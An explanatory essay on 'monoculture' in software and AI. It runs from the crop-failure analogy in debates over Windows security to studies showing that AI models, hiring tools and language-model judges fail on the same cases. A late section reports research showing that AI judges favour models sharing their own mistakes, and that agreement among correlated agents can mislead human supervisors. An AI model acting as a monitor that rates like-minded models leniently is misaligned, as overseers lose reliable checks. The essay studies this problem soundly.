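Writers on computer security began comparing software with crops around 2000, when most personal computers ran Microsoft Windows and a single flaw could expose nearly all of them to the same virus. Researchers later extended the comparison to employers and lenders that rely on the same algorithm. As examples of crop failure, these writers usually cite the Irish famine and the boll weevil, an insect that ruined American cotton farmers. The 1970 corn blight would have suited many of their arguments better, but neither the best-known report on Windows nor the main mathematical model of shared algorithms mentions it.

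### Potatoes, cotton and Windows

Strassmann, who had run information systems at Kraft and taught at the National Defense University in Washington, described the Irish famine before discussing Microsoft in *the pernicious characteristics of monocultures*. He wrote that the Irish had relied on one or two high-yielding kinds of potato and so lost the genetic variety that normally saves part of a crop. He thought that Microsoft's growing network of similar, interconnected systems would eventually make a universal crash possible.

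John Quarterman, whose company measured internet performance, used cotton for the comparison early in 2002. He described how the boll weevil had spread from Texas in the 1890s to Georgia by 1920, bankrupting farmers who grew little besides cotton. Farmers and their bankers had liked the crop because it had a dependable market. Oklahoma had not prepared, even though the weevil had been in neighbouring Texas for years. Quarterman pointed out that almost all the recent attacks on the internet had hit two Microsoft products, the email program Outlook and the web server IIS. He wanted companies to monitor the whole network and choose their internet providers with failures in mind, and he sold a service for doing this.

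The argument became a public controversy in September 2003, when Geer, Pfleeger, Quarterman and four other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on Microsoft. *CyberInsecurity* cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. It distinguished between having spare machines and having different ones. A spare computer protects its owner against a random breakdown, because two machines rarely break at the same moment, but not against an attack on a flaw that both machines share.

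Geer and colleagues worried most about what they called cascade failure, in which each infected computer goes on to attack others. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, had already caused this kind of contagion on the internet. They blamed uniformity, but they also thought Microsoft's code was unusually complex and full of flaws, and that the company deliberately tied its programs together so that customers could not easily leave.

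"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" proposed removing the danger of monoculture by allowing no operating system to run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. This seems too optimistic under the contagion formula R = R0 × s, where R is the number of machines each infected machine infects, R0 is that number when every machine is vulnerable, and s is the share that are vulnerable. A worm that would spread from each infected machine to 20 others in an all-Windows network would still spread to 10 if half the machines ran something else. The limit would halve the number of computers a worm could reach, but a fast worm would still infect most of the vulnerable half.

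The report itself refers only to farming in general. It says that farmers who grow more than one crop will not lose everything "when the next blight hits". But when the report's authors presented it to journalists by telephone, they cited the Irish famine and the boll weevil as disasters that resulted from growing single strains, according to Barr's *Potatoes, Cotton, and Cyber Insecurity*.

Neither example fits that description well. Irish farmers grew dozens of potato varieties, and the blight killed the other common ones as well as the Lumper. The cotton farmers' problem was their dependence on a single crop, and many recovered by planting corn, soybeans and peanuts. Cotton was therefore a monoculture of one species, while the potato story is usually told as a monoculture of one variety. Cotton growers needed another crop, but potato growers might have managed with a resistant potato if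 one had been available.

Daniel Geer, the report's lead author, lost his job as chief technology officer of @stake, a security company that did business with Microsoft, because of the report. Both companies denied that Microsoft had played any part in this. Critics could question the report's independence because its publisher, a trade association, had opposed Microsoft during the American antitrust case, although Geer said that he had approached the association with the idea.

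### The replies to Geer

Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the dominance of Windows was a security risk but found the report unsatisfactory. He endorsed an argument from the technology site The Register that the real fault was Microsoft's poor design, which the popularity of Windows merely magnified. In theory, everyone could safely use the same system if it were well designed, just as a crop with one cytoplasm would be safe if no disease could exploit that cytoplasm. But it is hard to know in advance that a shared design is safe. T cytoplasm, for example, looked sound for about a decade of wide use.

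The developer Mike Gunderloy was more dismissive in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004). He was responding partly to a 2002 letter by two biologists, who wrote that an "electronic monoculture" made both communication and contagion easier. Gunderloy noted that the Apache web server ran more websites than Microsoft's IIS but had not suffered comparable worms, so popularity alone could not explain the attacks on Microsoft. This is a good point against a simple version of the monoculture argument, but Geer and colleagues had already blamed the combination of dominance and flaws.

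Gunderloy also objected that "computers are not potatoes", because programmers can repair software while people are using it. His example was Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database in 2003. He wrote that Microsoft's programmers responded by working around the clock on a patch. But Geer and colleagues reported that the patch had existed for six months when Slammer struck. The worm spread because many users had not installed it. A software company can produce a patch much faster than a seed company can grow new seed, but the patch protects only the machines on which it is installed.

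In Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*, a printed exchange between the two men, Microsoft's Dave Aucsmith focused on cost and compared a business's computers to an airline's fleet. An airline standardises its fleet, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case one has a design fault, because every extra type costs more to buy, operate and maintain. Aucsmith was replying to an essay in which Geer had argued that monocultures have hidden costs, such as the increasing amounts of fertiliser, pesticide and surveillance that a uniform field needs. Geer thought the hidden subsidy in computing was the labour of the people who keep the systems running.

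Aucsmith also questioned whether software monocultures existed. In *Monocultures are hard to find in practice* (2003), he argued that it was unclear what counted as "essentially the same software", since copies of Windows differ in version and configuration. Corn hybrids from rival companies also differed in many ways in 1970, but those differences did not protect them because none affected their susceptibility to T-toxin. Differences between copies of Windows likewise help only if they affect the flaw that an attacker is using.

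Geer defended his case again in 2004 in a debate with Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, at a computing conference. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports that Geer compared companies that used only Windows with farmers who had stubbornly grown only cotton. Charney replied that Slammer had infected a tiny fraction of 1 percent of the machines on the internet but had measurably slowed the network with its traffic. If so few machines could do such damage, he said, the world would need millions of operating systems rather than two.

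Charney's argument works better for damage that spreads to everyone through a shared network than for damage to the infected machines themselves, such as stolen or deleted data. A computer without the flaw does not suffer that second kind of damage, however many of its neighbours do.

By 2010 Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, had come to agree partly with the critics. *Software Monoculture* still began with the Irish famine, and Schneier mistakenly wrote that the Irish had planted only one variety of potato. But he now thought the original analysis had serious flaws. The Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion that it could have infected, at most about 1 percent. Machines with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates, so they were less alike than potatoes of one variety.

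Schneier also thought that a company gained little by running two systems instead of one. South American farmers had hundreds of potato varieties, whereas a company with two operating systems would have only those two, would need more expertise to secure both, and might even be easier to break into. Suppose each of three systems has an independent 10 percent chance of having an exploitable flaw. A company that runs only one has a 10 percent chance of being open to attack, and the attacker can then take over every machine. If it runs all three, the chance that at least one is open rises to 27 percent, while the chance that all three are open falls to 0.1 percent. Running all three is therefore better for a company that could survive losing a third of its machines, but worse for one that a single compromised machine would ruin.

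### Diversity inside a single product

Some of the earliest research on software monocultures came from computer scientists trying to imitate animal immune systems, which differ from one individual to the next. They proposed making each copy of a program slightly different in ways its user would never notice. This gives users some of the benefits of diversity without buying different products.

An attack often depends on knowing exactly where a program stores something in memory. If each computer arranges its memory differently, an attack written for one will usually fail on another. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Microsoft would build this kind of variation into its next operating system, Windows Vista, and that Geer felt "total vindication". His reaction was partly justified, because Microsoft had adopted his principle, though in a form that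 let it keep its market share.

The US Air Force decided to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, two computer scientists at Cornell, held a workshop in October 2007 to consider the risks. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), advised the Air Force to go ahead, provided that it moved quickly to Windows Vista and worked to introduce similar variation into other programs.

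They reasoned that many break-ins exploit mistakes in how a computer is set up. Experts can set up one standard configuration carefully but cannot check thousands of different ones. Once those mistakes are gone, attackers will look for errors in the software itself, to which a uniform system is especially vulnerable. Random variation is meant to protect against such attacks. Real diversity has a further drawback in networks whose machines trust one another, because an attacker who gets into the weakest machine can use that trust to reach the rest.

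Birman and Schneider acknowledged that their advice depended on how common configuration mistakes were, and that the workshop had no data on this. They also noted that random variation often turns a successful break-in into a crash. This protects secrets but is little help to a military commander who needs the computer to keep working.

Their report discusses crops only in general terms and doesn't mention a specific crop failure. In 2009 they published an article on the same subject, which later writers on algorithms cite for the comparison with agriculture.

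### Why crop failures were attractive examples

A crop failure is easy to picture because fields turn brown and people go hungry, whereas most people who depend on software can't see its weaknesses. But famous disasters are a biased sample. Writers who start from the Irish famine leave out the uniform crops that did well, such as the Cavendish bananas that grew for decades in soil where Gros Michel had died.

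The histories also show how people making sensible choices can create dangerous uniformity across a country without any of them deciding on it. Farmers grew cotton because it had a reliable market, seed companies used T cytoplasm because it saved wages, and companies put Windows on every desk because it saved on training and repairs.

The 1970 blight is a much better example of hidden dependence than those the writers chose. Irish labourers knew they depended on potatoes, and office workers knew they were using Windows, but American farmers in 1970 could buy several brands of seed without knowing that all of them contained T cytoplasm. The nearest equivalent in Birman and Schneider's report is their warning about standards. Rival companies may write entirely different programs that all run JavaScript, a common language for web pages, and a weakness in the standard can affect them all.

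Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms with shared components, can be hidden in the same way. Someone who applies to five employers has no obvious way to know whether all five use the same software to sort applications.

### When a better algorithm leads to worse hiring

Lawyers and computer scientists brought the farming comparison into the study of decisions made by algorithms. In 2014 the law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale wrote that credit assessment had failed in the financial crisis "like monocultural-farming technology vulnerable to one unanticipated bug". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan quoted this remark and mentioned the danger a single pathogen poses to crops. They asked whether a shared algorithm could do harm even when nothing unusual happened.

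In their model, two firms each want to hire one of the same n candidates. The firms cannot see the candidates' true values, x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ, so each uses a noisy ranking that tends to put better candidates higher but contains errors. The firms move in random order, and each hires the highest candidate in its ranking who is still available.

Each of the two firms can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The evaluators are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, including any mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan measure social welfare by adding up the true values of the two people hired.

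A simple case with three candidates shows what can go wrong. The best candidate is worth 100 to either firm, and the other two are worth nothing. Every ranking puts the best candidate either first or last. A firm's own evaluator puts that person first 50 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 70 percent of the time. The table gives the average value of each firm's hire, allowing for the random order.

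| Rankings used | Firm A's hire | Firm B's hire | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own evaluators | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| A uses the algorithm, B its own evaluator | 52.5 | 32.5 | 85 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 35 | 35 | 70 |

With two independent evaluators, the firms miss the best candidate only if both evaluators make a mistake, which happens 25 percent of the time. When both firms use the algorithm, they miss the best candidate whenever it makes a mistake, which happens 30 percent of the time, because the second firm is working from the same list and can't correct the first.

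Each firm nevertheless has a good reason to adopt the algorithm. Switching raises Firm A's average from 37.5 to 52.5 if Firm B uses its own evaluator, and from 32.5 to 35 if Firm B already uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore switch and end up worse off than if the algorithm had never existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver chooses the route that looks fastest.

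They prove that this can happen whenever the rankings meet two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better on average than the second candidate on that list. This makes independence useful, because a hiring committee would do better to make its second hire from a fresh ranking than from the old one. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival has used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then less likely to have taken the best person.

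The proof starts with an algorithm that is no better than a human evaluator. If one firm uses it, the other prefers to keep its own evaluator. The algorithm's accuracy then rises until the second firm would do equally well either way, which happens at 66.7 percent in the example. At that point, a firm that shares the algorithm with its rival does only as well as if it had kept its own evaluator while the rival used the algorithm. That is worse than if neither firm had the algorithm, because the rival has become a stronger competitor. A slightly more accurate algorithm gives both firms a definite reason to adopt it, but still leaves them worse off than if neither had it.

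By the theorem, at least one better algorithm causes this harm at any level of human accuracy, but not every better algorithm has to. In the example, the algorithm makes things worse only if its accuracy is between 66.7 and 75 percent. Below that range, at least one firm would keep its own evaluator. Above it, two firms using the algorithm find the best candidate more often than two independent evaluators would. Still, even with a 90 percent accurate algorithm, it would be better for one firm to use an independent evaluator, because the two firms would then miss the best candidate only 5 percent of the time instead of 10.

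Kleinberg and Raghavan tested the conditions on standard models of ranking. In a random utility model, the evaluator ranks candidates by xᵢ + εᵢ/θ, where xᵢ is a candidate's value, εᵢ is a random error, and a higher θ means greater accuracy. The conditions hold for three candidates, whatever their values, if the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) or Laplace distribution. They always hold in the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ⁻ᵈ. Here d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, and a higher φ means greater accuracy.

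Other assumptions give different results. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard way to generate rankings, sharing an algorithm has no effect, so firms should use the most accurate ranking they can get. With Laplace errors and 15 candidates, a firm can even do better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate independent one.

The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are mostly small. With three firms, four candidates and Mallows rankings, each firm's average result fell from about 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two firms and normally distributed errors, the combined value fell by about 4 percent. They also showed that a positive combined value can turn negative if bad hires cost more in wages than they produce. Nobody can tell from the model alone how large the effect is in real hiring.

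Unlike the damage from a crop epidemic, this harm can occur without a shock. Until race T arrived, planting T-cytoplasm corn did not reduce yields in neighbouring fields of the same corn. In the model, the firms do worse even with no unusual candidates and no change in the algorithm, because they compete for the same people and overlook the same ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that such a loss could continue unnoticed because no sudden collapse would draw attention to it. A firm that compared the algorithm with its own evaluator would correctly find that the algorithm was better.

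### Rejection by every employer

Hiring worse candidates on average mainly hurts employers, but other researchers have worried more about the applicants. In 2022 Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman warned of "algorithmic leviathans", automated systems so widely used that a person rejected by one has nowhere else to go. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued the same year that shared algorithms could produce "outcome homogenization", in which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker.

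Suppose that five employers each reject 30 percent of applicants. If their decisions are independent, an applicant has a 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent, chance of being rejected by all five. If all five use the same algorithm with the same cut-off, that chance rises to 30 percent. Each employer rejects as many people as before, but now they all reject the same people, much as a shared weakness makes many fields fail in the same year.

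Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, recount a case from Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book on harmful algorithms. Firm after firm rejected a job applicant named Kyle Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same test, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition. An eccentric manager at one firm might have rejected him for the same reason, but Behm could then have applied to other firms.

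Bommasani and colleagues were especially concerned that shared algorithms would exclude groups that already faced discrimination. Creel and Hellman thought it was wrong to shut anyone out of a whole field of opportunities, even if the reason was an arbitrary quirk of the software unrelated to race, sex or any other recognised group.

Creel later grounded this in contractualism, a moral theory that judges rules by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. She argues that people whom a shared system excludes everywhere could reasonably reject it if a cheap, practical alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than shift it to others. She suggests that each firm add some randomness to its screening, so that an applicant who narrowly fails at one firm might pass at another.

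The argument holds only if rejection at one firm makes rejection at the next more likely. Researchers have since measured how often this happens with real systems. Hedden and Raghavan dispute whether a shared algorithm would leave more people without work, since it does not by itself change the number of jobs.

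## Evidence that AI systems fail on the same cases

Commercial image and speech systems, language models and hiring software all fail on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent, partly because some cases are hard for any system. Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining overlap comes from shared data, models or suppliers.

### Cases that every system gets wrong

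The simplest measure compares the observed share of cases that all the systems get wrong with the share expected if their errors were independent. The expected share is the product of the systems' individual error rates.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied this measure to nine commercial systems from six companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three systems identified emotions in photographs of faces, three recognised spoken commands, and three classified text as positive or negative. The results covered 11 datasets and the years 2020 to 2022.

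On DIGIT, a set of spoken digits, the three speech systems got 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent of the recordings wrong. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 of the recordings, or 2.7 percent. In fact, all three failed on 12.9 percent, almost five times as many. Shared failures were more common than expected on all 11 datasets. The table shows four of these datasets, with the expected rates calculated the same way.

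| Dataset | Task | Error rates of the three systems | All fail, expected | All fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| FER+ | emotions in faces | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| WAIMAI | positive or negative text | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| FLUENT | spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

The ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate can be misleading when the systems are accurate. On FLUENT it is about 260, mainly because the expected rate is so small. A more useful measure is the share of the best system's errors that both other systems also make. This is similar on the two datasets, at 59 percent on DIGIT and 53 percent on FLUENT. On either dataset, when the best system misunderstands a speaker, there is only about an even chance that at least one of the others will do better.

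These shared failures were also slow to disappear. When a system improved from one year to the next, errors that both rivals also made were 27 percent of the errors it could have corrected, but only about 10 percent of those it did correct. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 78 shared failures on WAIMAI and created 78 new ones.

Systems can fail on the same cases because those cases are hard, even if the systems share no flaw. Suppose three systems each fail on 56 percent of the hardest quarter of cases and 8 percent of the rest, which is 20 percent overall. If their errors are independent within each group, all three will fail together on 4.4 percent of cases. That is more than five times the 0.8 percent expected if their errors were independent across all cases.

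Toups and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Ten people had labelled each face in FER+, and the systems failed together more often on faces that divided the labellers. But all three systems failed on some faces that nearly everyone labelled alike. Difficulty alone could account for the results across the 11 datasets only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average.

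The team also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. On the cases both dermatologists got right, the models failed together about as often as expected if their errors were independent. On the cases both dermatologists got wrong, the models failed together more often than expected. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, so shared failure is not unique to AI. On the darkest skin, however, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected, while the dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone. That gap seems more likely to come from something the models shared, perhaps too few pictures of dark skin in their training data, than from the difficulty of the cases, though two models are a very small sample.

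The reason every system fails the same person affects the remedy, though it may not matter to that person. Buying from a different company is unlikely to help if the case is hard for every system.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Accurate systems agree often simply because they are both right. Two models that are each 90 percent accurate, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. For two models that are 50 percent accurate, the figure is only 50 percent. A standard correction, called error consistency, is:

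(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two 90 percent models agree on 91 percent of questions, they score 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement. The two weaker models would have to agree on 75 percent to get the same score.

This measure treats two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) changes it so that models agree only if they choose the same answer. The new version, CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so two models that split their probability almost evenly between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose different ones.

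Goel's team applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They used two public leaderboards, Helm and one run by the company Hugging Face.

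| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more than others, but more accurate models also agreed more, even when they shared neither. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

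The chance figures assume a model that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any wrong option, but test writers usually try to make at least one wrong option tempting. If 70 percent of mistaken answers go to one option and 15 percent to each of the other two, two independent models that are both wrong will pick the same option 53.5 percent of the time, not far below the 60 percent on Helm.

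### How much of the overlap is difficulty?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards and got a very different result. One of them, Nikhil Garg, had also worked on the earlier study. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j answers question i correctly is:

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ converts the total into a probability. Any agreement beyond what these quantities predict counts as excess correlation.

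When Jo and colleagues treated all questions as equally easy, they found strong excess correlation, as the earlier studies had. When they let difficulty vary, most of the excess disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Goel's team had also considered difficulty, but found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not an important factor.

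The new result does not prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates how hard a question is from the models' own answers. If every model fails on the same kind of question, those questions look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. These models probably share much of their design and training, yet the excess correlation among them nearly disappeared. It returned as the team added models from other companies, which correctly answered some of the questions that OpenAI's models had missed. Worf and Arny needed a similar comparison at Hancock, where they grew inbreds with and without T cytoplasm.

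On Helm, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were nearly independent or all much the same. The Hugging Face models were more varied and gave better evidence of shared failure. They fell into two clusters that matched who had built them more closely than which subjects they were good at. Kim's figures therefore fairly describe how often models make the same mistake, but overstate how much of this comes from the way companies build them.

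All of this evidence is from older models. The newest models in Kim's study date from late 2024, and Jo and colleagues reused the same leaderboards. None of these three studies tested whether errors have continued to converge in the much more capable models of 2026.

### Shared data, shared models and copied answers

If many customers use the same model with the same settings and inputs, they get the same errors, but even a little variation helps. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 open and commercial language models on six prediction tasks, with four wordings of the instructions. Changing the wording produced some diversity even within a single model. Different models did behave similarly, but it was rare for all of them to reject the same person.

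Partial sharing is harder to study because companies seldom disclose what went into their products. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, therefore trained their own models. In one experiment, they trained three models on American census records to predict whether people had a job, health insurance, or an income above a certain level relative to the poverty line. They trained the models either all on the same people or each on a separate group of the same size. Sharing the training data reliably made the models fail the same individuals more often, especially when the datasets were small.

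The researchers expected the same result from sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, but the results were mixed. Models failed much more alike when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged foundation model than when they retrained the whole model. A shared foundation model is therefore less like T cytoplasm than it first appears, because retraining can alter the part of a model that causes the failure, while backcrossing never altered the cytoplasm.

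In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) explain mathematically why the problem of shared data is hard to fix. They separate errors caused by randomness in training from those caused by the data. If a model gets a particular case wrong in 20 percent of training runs on a given dataset, five independent runs will all get it wrong only 0.03 percent of the time. Training more models on the same data therefore works well against errors caused by randomness.

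Models trained on the same data may all fail people who are missing from it. Suppose a group makes up one person in 1,000, and a model can judge its members correctly only if the training data includes at least one of them. A random sample of 1,000 people contains nobody from the group with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent, and then every model trained on it may reject the same qualified people. With 5,000 people, the probability falls to 0.7 percent. This figure is the same whether five companies collect 1,000 records each or share one set of 5,000, because in both cases all their models fail the group only if none of the 5,000 records includes a member. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to reduce the probability of shared failure to γ grows in proportion to log(1/γ).

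Training one model on another's answers, called distillation, can also pass on errors. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that weaknesses an attacker could exploit in a large model may spread unnoticed to every smaller model distilled from it. Goel's team compared only models from different developers, partly to exclude distillation, but it could still affect their results because a developer can train on a rival's outputs.

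### Rejection by one hiring vendor

The best evidence from real decisions about people comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. A model trained on the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in a role then scored each applicant. Some models were used for several positions. On average, the models recommended against 41.8 percent of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

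Ten percent of the people who applied for four positions got no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied for ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, the figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. The researchers' own baseline used each position's actual rejection rate, and it was also significantly lower than the observed rate however many positions people applied for.

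Employers seldom used the same model. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies through the same one. More often, different models scored the same game results, because pymetrics kept an applicant's results for 330 days and 12 of the games were common to every position. Poor results could therefore count against an applicant in later applications during that period.

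The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and at least 52 of the models recommended each applicant. But applicants who chose from the kinds of jobs that similar people had applied for would need 25 applications to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The team suggests that the excess of such rejections at pymetrics may be a feature of centralised screening.

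The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, apart from traits such as race and age, so there were no consistently weak candidates for every company to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and some would fail at many companies even if each used its own test. The pymetrics records show that rejections clustered on the same people, but they contain no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they don't show how many of those people would have been accepted if the companies had used a variety of tests.

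Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with language models, using real résumés and job descriptions. Each of 20 firms picked one of 20 models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen applicants independently. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job.

In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, because those the model rated highly received several offers and could choose among them. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, although those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did. This fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, in which a shared algorithm stops being harmful once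 it is accurate enough.

### Similar answers to open questions

Many requests to language models, such as asking for a poem, have no wrong answer, so researchers measure how similar the responses are. The best-known study is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). According to the blog ClawSouls, in the study's main example 25 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The 1,250 answers reportedly fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

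Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the example and found that the answers did not form two groups. They also objected to the baseline, which compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter baseline, and the models reliably gave more varied answers when asked for variety. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

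A single model's output can also be less varied than its training data. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) describes models that write only positive reviews of books on which human readers disagreed. This can happen whether or not other companies' models write the same reviews.

### When agents check one another's work

Developers increasingly have several AI agents check a piece of work and treat their agreement as a sign that the work is right. If all the agents run on the same model, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

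Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 99.9 percent of the time. Now suppose that on 10 percent of questions they all make the same mistake because of a flaw in the model they share, and that their other errors are independent. If each agent is still right 80 percent of the time overall, a unanimous answer is right only 83 percent of the time.

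Adding agents makes unanimity even less reliable. With 20 agents, a unanimous answer is right only 46 percent of the time, because the agents always agree on questions that expose their shared flaw, while at least one of them will usually make a mistake on an ordinary question. A majority vote would do better, but could never be right more than 90 percent of the time. The Australian nonprofit Gradient Institute (2026) warns that people who supervise such systems may mistake this agreement for reliability.

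Using a different model as the checker helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the model it checks. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy. The largest Qwen2.5 model, for example, accepted 71 percent of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67 percent of those from a Llama model. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent against 41). Kim and colleagues found the same problem on Helm, where a judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

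Diversity helps only if it adds new information. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, firms hired best when they shared one ranking that combined many independent estimates. Firms with separate rankings did slightly worse, and firms that shared one ordinary ranking did worst. A team of agents could likewise safely use one common answer if it combined independent estimates.

### A simulation of fertiliser advice

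Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, considers what might happen if thousands of Moroccan cereal farms took fertiliser advice from the same AI model. Errors that vary from farm to farm largely cancel out across the country, but an error in the model itself makes every farm use too much or too little fertiliser at the same time. Adding more farms does not reduce this shared error, as in the variance formula for crop losses.

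Belgaid took the accuracy of nine types of model from real tests on barley, wheat and maize, but estimated the harm from shared errors entirely by simulation. He assumed that a quarter of each model's error was common to all its users, that these common errors were independent between models, and that errors shared across 10,000 farms carried a heavy extra penalty. He then divided the farms among the three best models for each crop, allowing average error to rise by no more than 10 percent.

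Under these assumptions, diversification reduced the total modelled loss by 11 to 42 percent, depending on the crop. The share of farms still using the best model ranged from 57 percent for silage maize to 92 percent for irrigated wheat. When Belgaid assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the models' common errors, the reduction fell to between 1 and 16 percent, and at 0.95 it almost disappeared.

He did not measure the actual correlation, but there is reason to think it is high. For each crop, the models learned from the same records and used the same six facts about location and soil, so by Cohen's argument a gap in those records would affect them all. They also learned to reproduce the recommendations of a single service, Fertimap, rather than to predict how crops respond to fertiliser. If Fertimap's advice is wrong for some kind of soil, all nine types of model will tend to repeat the mistake,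 and it will be scored as correct in the tests.

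## Where the crop comparison fails for shared AI systems

The corn blight helps explain how people can come to depend on one part without knowing it, but it is less helpful for understanding how failures in AI systems start, how quickly anyone can repair them and who would notice. Some differences make shared AI systems safer than T-cytoplasm corn, and others make them more dangerous.

Hedden and Raghavan, who defend shared algorithms, warn against condemning them on the strength of "a quick analogy with agriculture". They have in mind a farm that plants a single species. American corn in 1970 is a closer match to shared AI systems because many different products shared one component, but it still differs from them in several ways.

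### Errors that do not spread

In 1970, each blighted field made the fields around it more likely to become blighted. Most shared AI errors are instead common-cause failures, like crop damage from a late frost. Two users get the same wrong answer from a language model because the flaw was in the model from the start, and the first error does not make the second more likely.

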